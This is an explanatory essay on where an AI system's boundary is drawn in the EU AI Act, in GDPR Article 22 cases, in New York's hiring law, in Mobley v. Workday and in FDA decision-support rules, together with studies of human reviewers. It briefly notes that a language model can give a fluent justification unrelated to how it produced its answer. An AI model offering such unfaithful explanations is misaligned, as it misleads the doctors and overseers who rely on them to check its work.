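# Where an AI System Begins and Ends: Human Reviewers, Living Neurons and Tool-Using Agents in Regulation, Testing and Liability

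## What counts as an AI system, and why the boundary matters

An AI system is, roughly, a machine that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. People who write or apply AI laws, test AI for safety or handle lawsuits over it have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. This line is the system boundary. A trained model nearly always falls inside it. The search tool the model calls, the database it reads, the filter on its output and the person who approves the result can fall on either side, depending on who draws the line and for what purpose.

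Credit scoring is a simple case. A program computes a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and a bank clerk reads the score and grants or refuses the loan. The system could be the program alone, with the clerk as its user. It could also be the program and the clerk together, because a score changes nothing for the applicant until somebody acts on it. An inspector who counts only the program as the system will check whether its scores predict repayment, while one who includes the clerk will also want to know how often the clerk departs from the score.

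### From a textbook diagram to Article 3(1)

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, allowed for a person to be part of an AI system. Its expert group on AI drew up a scheme in 2018, published the following year, which the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* still sets out. In this scheme, a system has sensors, operational logic and actuators. Sensors collect data from the environment. Operational logic interprets the data in light of an objective and produces a recommendation, prediction or decision. Actuators change the environment based on that output. Sensors and actuators can be machines or people. The page's first example is credit scoring, where the system takes in borrower data and human-written rules and produces a score as a recommendation on whether to approve the loan. Under this scheme, the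 clerk who acts on the score can be the system's actuator.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that if a system must have all three elements, a program that only computes a score is not an AI system, because nothing in it acts on the world. The program and the clerk together do form a system, but it is a hybrid of human and machine, and few people use the term "AI system" that way. According to the paper, people in later years often avoided this difficulty by describing such arrangements as AI with a low level of autonomy.

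The scheme came from the third edition (2009) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig describe an agent as an architecture plus a program, where the architecture is the sensors, the actuators and the computing device. They distinguish the program, which runs on a physical machine, from the agent function, the abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to what it does next. They use "model" more narrowly, to mean knowledge of how the world works, which some agents use to predict things they cannot observe, such as food going off in a closed fridge. Another part of the agent chooses the action.

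Sun and colleagues follow these terms through three OECD texts. In 2019 the OECD's experts renamed the agent an "AI system" and the agent function "operational logic", and kept "model" for a representation of the environment. In its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD merged operational logic and model into one term, "AI model". The diagram put the AI model where operational logic had been, but the written definition still described a representation of the world. For simplicity, the OECD also combined "acting" with "outcomes", so the diagram no longer separately showed the step at which a clerk acts on a score. The third text, an explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024), accompanied a revised definition of an AI system. Sun and colleagues find five descriptions of a model in it, including a component of a system, a representation, and any function from inputs to outputs. The OECD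 also wrote there that its definition deliberately leaves liability and responsibility aside.

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the new version now appears in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD gave a reason for each change. The old definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The new one allows objectives to be explicit or implicit, because a large language model acquires some of its objectives by imitating human text and through human feedback, without anyone programming them in. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover generative AI. It also dropped the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" because readers might think it meant that one system's autonomy rises and falls over time.

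EU lawmakers adopted most of this text in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the regulation that has governed AI in the EU since 2024, but kept the phrase that the OECD had dropped. The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change Article 3(1), as the redline in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Neither the OECD's current definition nor the EU's mentions sensors or actuators. Each describes a machine-based system whose outputs can influence an environment. Neither expressly classifies the clerk, but the natural reading is that the clerk is no longer part of the system and is now part of the environment that the score influences.

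### Machine-based, with varying levels of autonomy

The main official reading of Article 3(1) is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which divides the definition into seven elements. A credit-score program that has learned from past loans meets them as follows.

| Element | How the credit-score program meets it |
|---|---|
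| 1. Machine-based | It is software running on the bank's computers |
| 2. Varying levels of autonomy | It computes the score without a person fixing the result |
| 3. Possible adaptiveness after deployment | Optional: it may keep learning from new repayments or stay as it was |
| 4. Explicit or implicit objectives | Its developers told it to minimise errors in predicting default |
| 5. Inference from input | It learned from old loans how income and debts relate to default |
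| 6. Outputs such as predictions or recommendations | It produces a score, perhaps with advice to lend or refuse |
| 7. Influence on an environment | The score affects whether the applicant gets the money |

A system need not have all seven elements at all times. The Commission distinguishes a building phase from a use phase, and an element may be present in only one.

The European Commission uses "machine-based" to mean that the system runs on hardware and software. The hardware includes processors, memory, storage, network devices and input/output interfaces, and the software includes code, operating systems and applications. In the Commission's reading, the term also covers quantum computers and even biological systems that provide computational capacity. Its list of components does not include the people who use the machine.

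The Commission sets a low bar for "varying levels of autonomy". Under Recital 12 in the Act's preamble, a system needs "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission takes this to exclude systems designed to run "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". An example would be an on-screen form on which the clerk chooses the points for every answer and types in the total. If the clerk instead types in the applicant's details and the program produces the score, the program has enough independence, because nobody controlled or specified that score by hand.

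So the condition concerns how the output is produced. What people do with the output afterwards affects what it is called, but not whether the program is an AI system. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that proposes a candidate. The proposal is a recommendation if a human evaluates it and a decision if the employer's software applies it automatically. The clerk's signature therefore makes the output a recommendation instead of a decision, but the program is still an AI system under the Act.

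The European Commission takes a similar view of which systems count as high-risk, the class that carries most of the Act's duties. According to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a system out of that class just by adding a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews, approves or acts on the machine's output before it has an effect.

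A program can still be too simple to meet the definition. The Commission's guidelines exclude software that follows only rules written by people, and software whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as always predicting the historical average. They also exclude systems used to improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The scope of this last exclusion is unclear. Logistic regression is the traditional technique behind credit scorecards, so excluding it altogether would take many banks' scores outside the Act, whatever the clerk's role. But the passage seems to be about tools that speed up calculations, and the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which counts against the wider exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle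 the point.

### Where the model stops and the system begins

The Act also puts duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Applying those duties requires distinguishing the model from the rest of the system. The Commission expressly left that distinction out of its 2025 guidelines, and the Act does not draw it either. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the definition of "general-purpose AI model" relies on the term "AI model", which the article does not define. Recital 97 adds only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

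Sun and colleagues looked elsewhere for a usable definition. They screened 896 academic records from three databases, included 37 in their review, and manually reviewed more than 80 policy, regulatory and standards documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, and 43 of an AI model. Many definitions of a model depended on a prior definition of a system, and most of the definitions from regulators and standards bodies could be traced to the OECD. The academic search covered only English-language work and the results lean towards Europe, so the OECD's dominance may partly reflect where they looked.

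Their own proposal applies to systems built on neural networks. They define an AI model as the trained parameters together with the architecture, meaning the exact computation that uses those parameters to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. To decide whether an element belongs to the model, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. They include the architecture for a separate reason, which is that parameters can do nothing without it.

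Suppose the bank replaces its old program with a tool built on a large language model. The model's developer supplies the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A software company adds a system prompt (instructions the model receives with every request), a database of the bank's lending policies from which the tool retrieves passages, and a filter that blocks any answer mentioning an applicant's religion. The company also trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that attaches to the model and tunes it to the bank's past loans. The test sorts these parts as follows.

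| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Disputable | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if built into the tool | No, it holds data | No |
| Output filter | Yes | Only if its makers trained it | Depends on the filter |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system prompt's status is disputable because Sun and colleagues class it as an input in their tables but say in their text that a stored prompt can be a core component. The classification doesn't matter, since a prompt contains no trained parameters.

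The filter is a more serious problem. A list of forbidden words is plainly outside the model. A trained filter passes both parts of the test, which suggests that it belongs to a model. But when Sun and colleagues discuss the AI Act, they treat output filters as system components and say no more about them. Their rule for combining parts can resolve this. Under that rule, trained parts belong to one model when they work together to produce a single inference and cannot do so separately. The adapter is useless without the language model, so the two form one model. A trained filter can classify text on its own, so it is better to regard it as a second model within the same system.

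The test's main merit is that it is easy to apply, but it does not measure how much each part affects what the tool does. Rewriting the system prompt can change the tool's behavior as thoroughly as training an adapter, even though only the adapter changes the model. In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, partly because of how they had modified the prompts around someone else's model.

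Companies do not use the terms consistently either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google kept the label "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also describes product-level safety filtering. Readers therefore cannot tell from the title what a developer tested.

Sun and colleagues leave open the large question of whether the external tools an AI agent calls are part of the AI system. Under their definition, the agent, which carries out several steps by calling these tools, is clearly a system, and the mechanism for calling them is part of it. They raise the same doubt about retrieved data, although they count a built-in retrieval database as a component.

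### What a boundary decides

Sun and colleagues judge a legal definition by whether it makes clear what the rule covers, which actor is responsible, and which changes trigger new obligations. A boundary serves the same three purposes in a test or a lawsuit.

The boundary of an AI system has to be settled first, because nobody examines what lies outside it. Clearview AI, a US company, matches photographs of faces against a database of images that it scraped from the web. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company accepted limits on access to its database of faceprints, the numerical descriptions it uses to match faces. The settlement did not restrict the recognition algorithm, which Clearview could still sell without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia looked at the whole pipeline and held that the faceprints were biometric data about identifiable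 people, and the company may not operate there. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law explain most of this contrast. Still, the American remedy was possible only because the parties treated the algorithm and the database as separable.

Responsibility also depends on the line between model and system. Under Article 3, the provider is whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. In the example, the software company that sells the scoring tool is the system's provider, the developer of the language model is the model's provider, the bank is the deployer, and the clerk is none of these. If an applicant is harmed, the distinction suggests that the software company is responsible when the cause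 is a badly written system prompt, and the model's developer when the cause is in the weights.

The boundary also affects when duties arise under the Act. Many begin when a provider places a system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. New duties can arise after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose the bank replaces its database of lending policies. Somebody must ask whether the change is substantial only if the database is part of the system. If it is part of the surroundings, the same system has merely received different input.

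Sun and colleagues do not claim that their line is the only correct one. They concede that someone could call it arbitrary, and they would have regulators revise or abandon it if it stopped matching real differences in who controls what. That seems right, because a boundary should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, which for safety is to make sure that somebody examines the things that can do harm.

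### A formula for what a test misses

The way a badly placed boundary lets a danger through can be written in one line. Let B stand for the components inside the boundary, and let c(B) be the capability that a test measures in them. In real use people add further components, X. Let T be the threshold at which a regulator or a developer would act. The test misses the risk when

c(B) < T ≤ c(B + X)

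Suppose a developer tests a language model and its system prompt on 100 tasks that it doesn't want everyone to be able to do, and decides to hold back any product that completes 60 or more. The model completes 45, so the developer releases it. Customers then connect it to a search engine and to software that lets it check its work and try again. With these additions, it completes 70. The score of 45 was accurate and the rule was sound, but the developer applied the rule to the model and system prompt alone (B), while customers were using them with the additions (B + X).

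The plus sign means "assembled with", not ordinary addition. A search engine might add 25 points to this model's score but only 2 to that of a weaker model that cannot use what it finds, so nobody can measure the model and the tools separately and add up the results. The additions change the release decision only if they are worth more than the margin by which the model passed. That margin was 15 points here, so additions worth 10 would have left the product at 55 and the decision unchanged.

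A company could also exploit the formula deliberately, by dividing a product into modules that each stay below the threshold. The European Commission anticipates this in its draft on high-risk systems. It would assess several AI systems as a single system when they work together so that their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

Drawing the boundary wider is not always safer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the scoring program wrongly refuses 12 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and the regulator's limit is 10. The program fails if it is tested alone, but passes with 7 if it is tested together with a careful clerk who spots 5 of the 12 mistakes. If the clerks in the branches are busy and accept whatever score appears, the real figure is still 12, even though the bank has a certificate for 7. Counting the clerk as part of the system makes sense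 only if the clerk in the test behaves like the clerks at work.

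## Credit scores and hiring software that a person signs off

A clerk who accepts every score on the screen is still formally the person who decides. EU data protection law and a New York City law on hiring software both exclude tools that merely inform a human decision. Lenders, employers and their software suppliers therefore benefit from describing the human's role as large, and applicants who think the software misjudged them have a reason to show otherwise.

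### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind "solely" to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone, and to a 1995 EU directive that extended the principle beyond the courts. The aim was to keep a human answerable for the outcome. Lawmakers treated human involvement as the protection, so the rule applies only where that protection is missing.

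A company may take such a decision by machine only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 imposes none of these requirements if a bank clerk genuinely takes the decision.

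A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score could itself be the decision.

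The Court of Justice of the EU answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It considered each condition of Article 22 in turn.

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges read this broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA computes its scores automatically, so the judges dealt with this condition in one paragraph.
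- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, and the judges held that this was significant enough.

The result depends on which act the judges chose to examine. They examined SCHUFA's calculation of the score, in which no clerk takes part, so it easily met the requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. They considered the bank's behaviour only as evidence of how much the score mattered. If they had examined the bank's refusal instead, they would have had to ask what the clerk did before signing.

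Their main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in legal protection. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank decided, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the bank could not supply it because it generally does not know how the bureau calculates the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, with one computing the score and another signing the refusal.

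It remains unclear how much reliance on the score is enough. The judges wrote that the lender must "draw strongly" on the score and that the score must play a "determining role", but they gave no measure for either. They also accepted the German court's finding of a high refusal rate without examining any bank's files.

A high refusal rate can also overstate a score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its clerks would have refused 90 of those 95 from payslips and bank statements alone, the score changed only five outcomes. If they would have refused only 40, it changed 55. To find out which is true, someone would have to give clerks a sample of files with the score hidden and compare their decisions. The judgment does not require a bank to do this.

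The test also makes the legal status of SCHUFA's work depend on its customers. The same score could be a decision if the bank always follows it but only preparation if the bank treats it as one factor among many, and SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The Court of Justice of the EU did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether the German law regulating the use of such scores was a valid legal basis for producing them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that without a valid basis SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

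### What the bureau has to explain

In a second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the firm had not properly explained the assessment. The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit.

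In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A firm cannot just give them a complex formula or describe every step of the computation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. For CK, that might mean learning whether a different address or age would have got her the phone. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. Austria could not keep a general rule that let firms refuse such requests to protect trade secrets.

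This gives the SCHUFA ruling practical effect, because the firm that knows how the score was produced must now explain it. It also makes the "solely" condition more important. The judges derived the right to an explanation from the rules on automated decisions under Article 22, so a bank that can show its clerk weighed the application independently may not owe this kind of explanation. An applicant could therefore be worse off with a human reviewer who catches no errors than with no reviewer.

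### An easier case, and a plan to change the rule

Regulators have less difficulty when no person is involved in a decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and for permanently deactivating drivers whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told reporters that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Another company could respond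 by hiring reviewers, but whether that would satisfy the law depends on what the reviewers do, which the Uber case did not test.

EU lawmakers are considering changes to Article 22 that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, the EU member states' first draft in the Council seemed to have dropped this structural change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

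A narrower change remained in a May 2026 draft (Council of the EU, 2026). The draft's preamble kept the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but added that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. A bank could then automate its loan decisions without having to show that a clerk couldn't make them. It would have less reason to keep a clerk for appearance's sake, and applicants would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the result. It is less clear how the change would help a credit bureau, since the applicant's contract is with the bank.

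Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but it is not law. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. The institutions must then agree on a text, and until they do, the judges' interpretation of Article 22 still applies.

### New York lets employers classify their own tools

Recruitment software falls under the same article in the EU, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to AI agents that screen CVs. The clearest evidence of how employers respond to such a boundary comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used by an employer "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer may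 use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the test in its rules. An employer's use of the output counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The following example applies the rules to an invented CV-scoring program.

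| How the employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 without opening their files | Yes, because nothing else counts |
| Gives the score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20% | Yes, because the score weighs most |
| Gives the score and the interview 40% each, and references 20% | No, because the score only ties for the greatest weight |
| Lets recruiters choose, but blocks any choice with a low score | Yes, because the score overrules the recruiter |

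The program and its possible biases are the same in all four rows. The rows differ in how the employer weights the output, which outsiders cannot see. Many employers have no written weights, because a recruiter looks at the score and the CV together and forms an impression. The employer then has to decide which row fits, probably with advice from a lawyer who knows that only one of the four avoids the cost of an audit. If the employer concludes that the rules don't apply to it, the law does not require it to announce or justify that conclusion.

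For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%). An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that its recruiters have enough discretion to take the tool outside the definition. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator cannot tell from a missing document whether the law required one.

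The audits that employers did publish are a poor guide to hiring software in general. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. The tools may be that even-handed, but the ratios may also be high because an employer with a bad result has an obvious motive to reconsider whether the law applies to it.

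The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, found enforcement ineffective in a December 2025 report. The city department had received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. Part of the problem was poor administration, which better training could fix. But to confirm a potential violation, an inspector has to find out how much weight recruiters gave the tool, and cannot learn this from a website. Complaints are also an unreliable way to find violations, since a rejected candidate who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool scored her.

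### Mobley v. Workday and the supplier as agent

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and employment agencies. In 2023, Derek Mobley instead sued a software supplier, Workday, in federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Many large employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that the employers had rejected him every time. Workday replied, much as SCHUFA had, that its customers make the hiring decisions.

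Judge Rita Lin threw out the first version of the complaint but allowed a revised one to proceed in July 2024. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because the complaint did not show that it found workers for employers, but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent. American anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and courts have held that a company can become an agent when an employer hands over a traditional function such as screening applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software screened applicants by recommending some and rejecting others. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no recruiter had read the application.

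Under Lin's reasoning, a company that supplies a spreadsheet or an email program does not become an agent when a recruiter uses it to reject people, because the software only carries out the recruiter's decision. Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decision. This distinction is more useful than whether a person formally approved the result, because it concerns what the software contributes. Many cases are still hard, since one product can both apply an employer's rule and help create one. A program told to reject anyone without a degree would be applying the employer's own rule, but if it had learned from past hires that people without degrees did badly, its supplier would have contributed to the rule.

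In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join. Workday had told her that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. In July 2025, she refused to exclude applicants whom HiredScore had scored or ranked, although Workday argued that HiredScore, a product it had bought from another company, was a separate technology. The court therefore had to decide where the system ended within Workday's own range of products. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Lin allowed the agency theory on the assumption that Mobley's allegations were true, and Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

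OQ and Mobley both applied the law to the supplier, but for different reasons. In OQ, the European judges treated the score itself as a decision, so the person scored had a right to information and the score needed legal grounds. In Mobley, Lin treated the supplier as standing in for the employer, so it could be liable for discrimination. Under her approach, Mobley does not have to prove that software decided alone, but he must show that employers delegated part of the hiring to Workday and that its tools put older applicants at a disadvantage.

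### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Exempting tools that have a human reviewer would make sense if reviewers usually spotted bad scores. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues tested this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). In their study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, either alone or with a simulated AI. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and signalled race through names and affinity groups. Participants who worked alone, or with an AI that had no racial preference, chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some remained vulnerable to the bias even when they thought the AI's recommendations were poor.

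The participants were not recruiters with a vacancy to fill, and a professional might be more careful. But because the candidates were equally good, no single recommendation was plainly wrong, and the bias showed only when the researchers counted across many choices. In real screening, too, each recommendation may look sensible to a recruiter who opens one file at a time, and checking each file carefully will not reveal a biased pattern across them.

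In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen describe an online experiment in which participants used a statistical risk score to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans or, in a separate part, how defendants would behave if released before trial. Green and Chen varied how they presented the score and how participants worked with it. Some variants improved the predictions. Participants could not judge the score's accuracy well under any variant, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways.

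Evidence from an actual workplace is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in the United States, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

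The difference probably comes from what the reviewers knew. The hotline staff had experience and had heard the caller's account, so they could notice when a score did not fit it. Green and Chen's participants had a short profile and a number. A bank clerk may be closer to the second group, particularly if the credit bureau keeps its factors secret. This inference compares three studies with different designs, and no one has yet confirmed it by giving the same reviewers more or less information in a real lending office. Still, the clerk needs the explanation that the judges required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as much as the applicant does, because neither can challenge a score without knowing what went into it.

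### Would "meaningful" review be enough?

The usual reply to these findings is that the law should count only real review. European data protection authorities already take this position. Their 2017 guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", as Rijo notes. Since February 2026, the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions if companies provide safeguards, and the test in its statute is now whether human involvement was "meaningful". California's rules, whose duties apply from January 2027, are more detailed. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

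Rules like these would help. California requires the reviewer to analyse each score together with other information, which a clerk who approves 300 an hour cannot do. A company that wants the exemption must at least pay for reviewers' time and training, and the hotline study suggests that such reviewers can be worth the cost.

But a reviewer who meets the conditions may still review badly. Wilson and colleagues' participants could choose any candidates they liked and had the CVs in front of them, yet many followed the biased recommendations. Training would have helped only if it had changed that behaviour, and somebody would have to measure whether it did.

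Measuring it takes more than counting how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine. Let e be the share of cases that the software gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose the software gets 10 of 100 loan applications wrong. The clerk corrects 5 of those errors but also reverses 6 of the 90 correct results, which leaves 11 errors, one more than the software made alone. An inspector could easily take the clerk's 11 reversals as proof of independent judgement.

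Ben Green made a similar argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. He found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty tool look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show evidence that the oversight works before they use the software. A bank could apply this to credit by mixing old applications with known outcomes into the clerk's queue, giving some of them deliberately false scores, and reporting d and f. If the bank could not show a benefit, it would lose the exemption and owe applicants the same explanation and right to contest that they would have if the software had decided alone.

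This would work less well for the errors that matter most in hiring. A bank eventually learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, though not whether those it refused would have. An employer has no agreed answer to which of two candidates was better, so planted files can test whether recruiters notice an invented qualification or a missing page, but not whether they pick the right person. Bias between groups appears only in totals across many decisions, so an employer would have to audit the software and the recruiters' final choices together, with recruiters working at their normal pace. The audit would have to cover every tool that scores applicants, because if employers could decide that their recruiters' judgement made it unnecessary, the problem that Wright and colleagues found in New York would return.

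## Medical software exempted because a doctor can review it

In the United States, whether medical software is regulated can depend on whether a doctor can review its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals on a patient's care, is exempt if it meets four conditions. The most important is that the professional can check the reasons behind the advice. Companies that sell exempt software do not have to show the FDA that it is safe or that it works.

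### The four conditions

To be exempt, a program must meet every condition in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains how it interprets each one in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. The program's purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
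2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a published treatment guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional check for themselves what each recommendation rests on, so that their own judgement, and not the software, is the main basis for decisions about a patient.

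The first two conditions concern the input data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device. The other two conditions concern the person who receives the output.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language who should use the program and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built it and how well it did in validation studies. The program should also tell the doctor if something is missing from the patient's record. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a named guideline. The program is exempt because the doctor can open the guideline and check. Another program, which suggests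 follow-up after a mammogram, is a device. Its developer says that it learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites, but does not adequately disclose which data it takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The fourth condition is about what the software is for, so a company can meet it without showing that any doctor has ever caught a mistake. Under the guidance, some developers may need to run usability tests, but an FDA official said at a March 2026 town hall that the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing would be enough (recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

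He also said that software built on a large language model can qualify if it sufficiently enables the doctor to review the basis for its advice. This is harder to judge than the kidney program because a language model can write a fluent justification that played no part in producing its answer. A doctor who finds that justification sensible has not reviewed the actual basis for the advice. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, had already asked whether clinical decision support software could explain itself in terms a doctor can understand.

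Congress let the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under device law, after a period for comment, if a program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But device law does not require the makers of exempt software to report injuries to the FDA, so the government may be slow to learn that it should act.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

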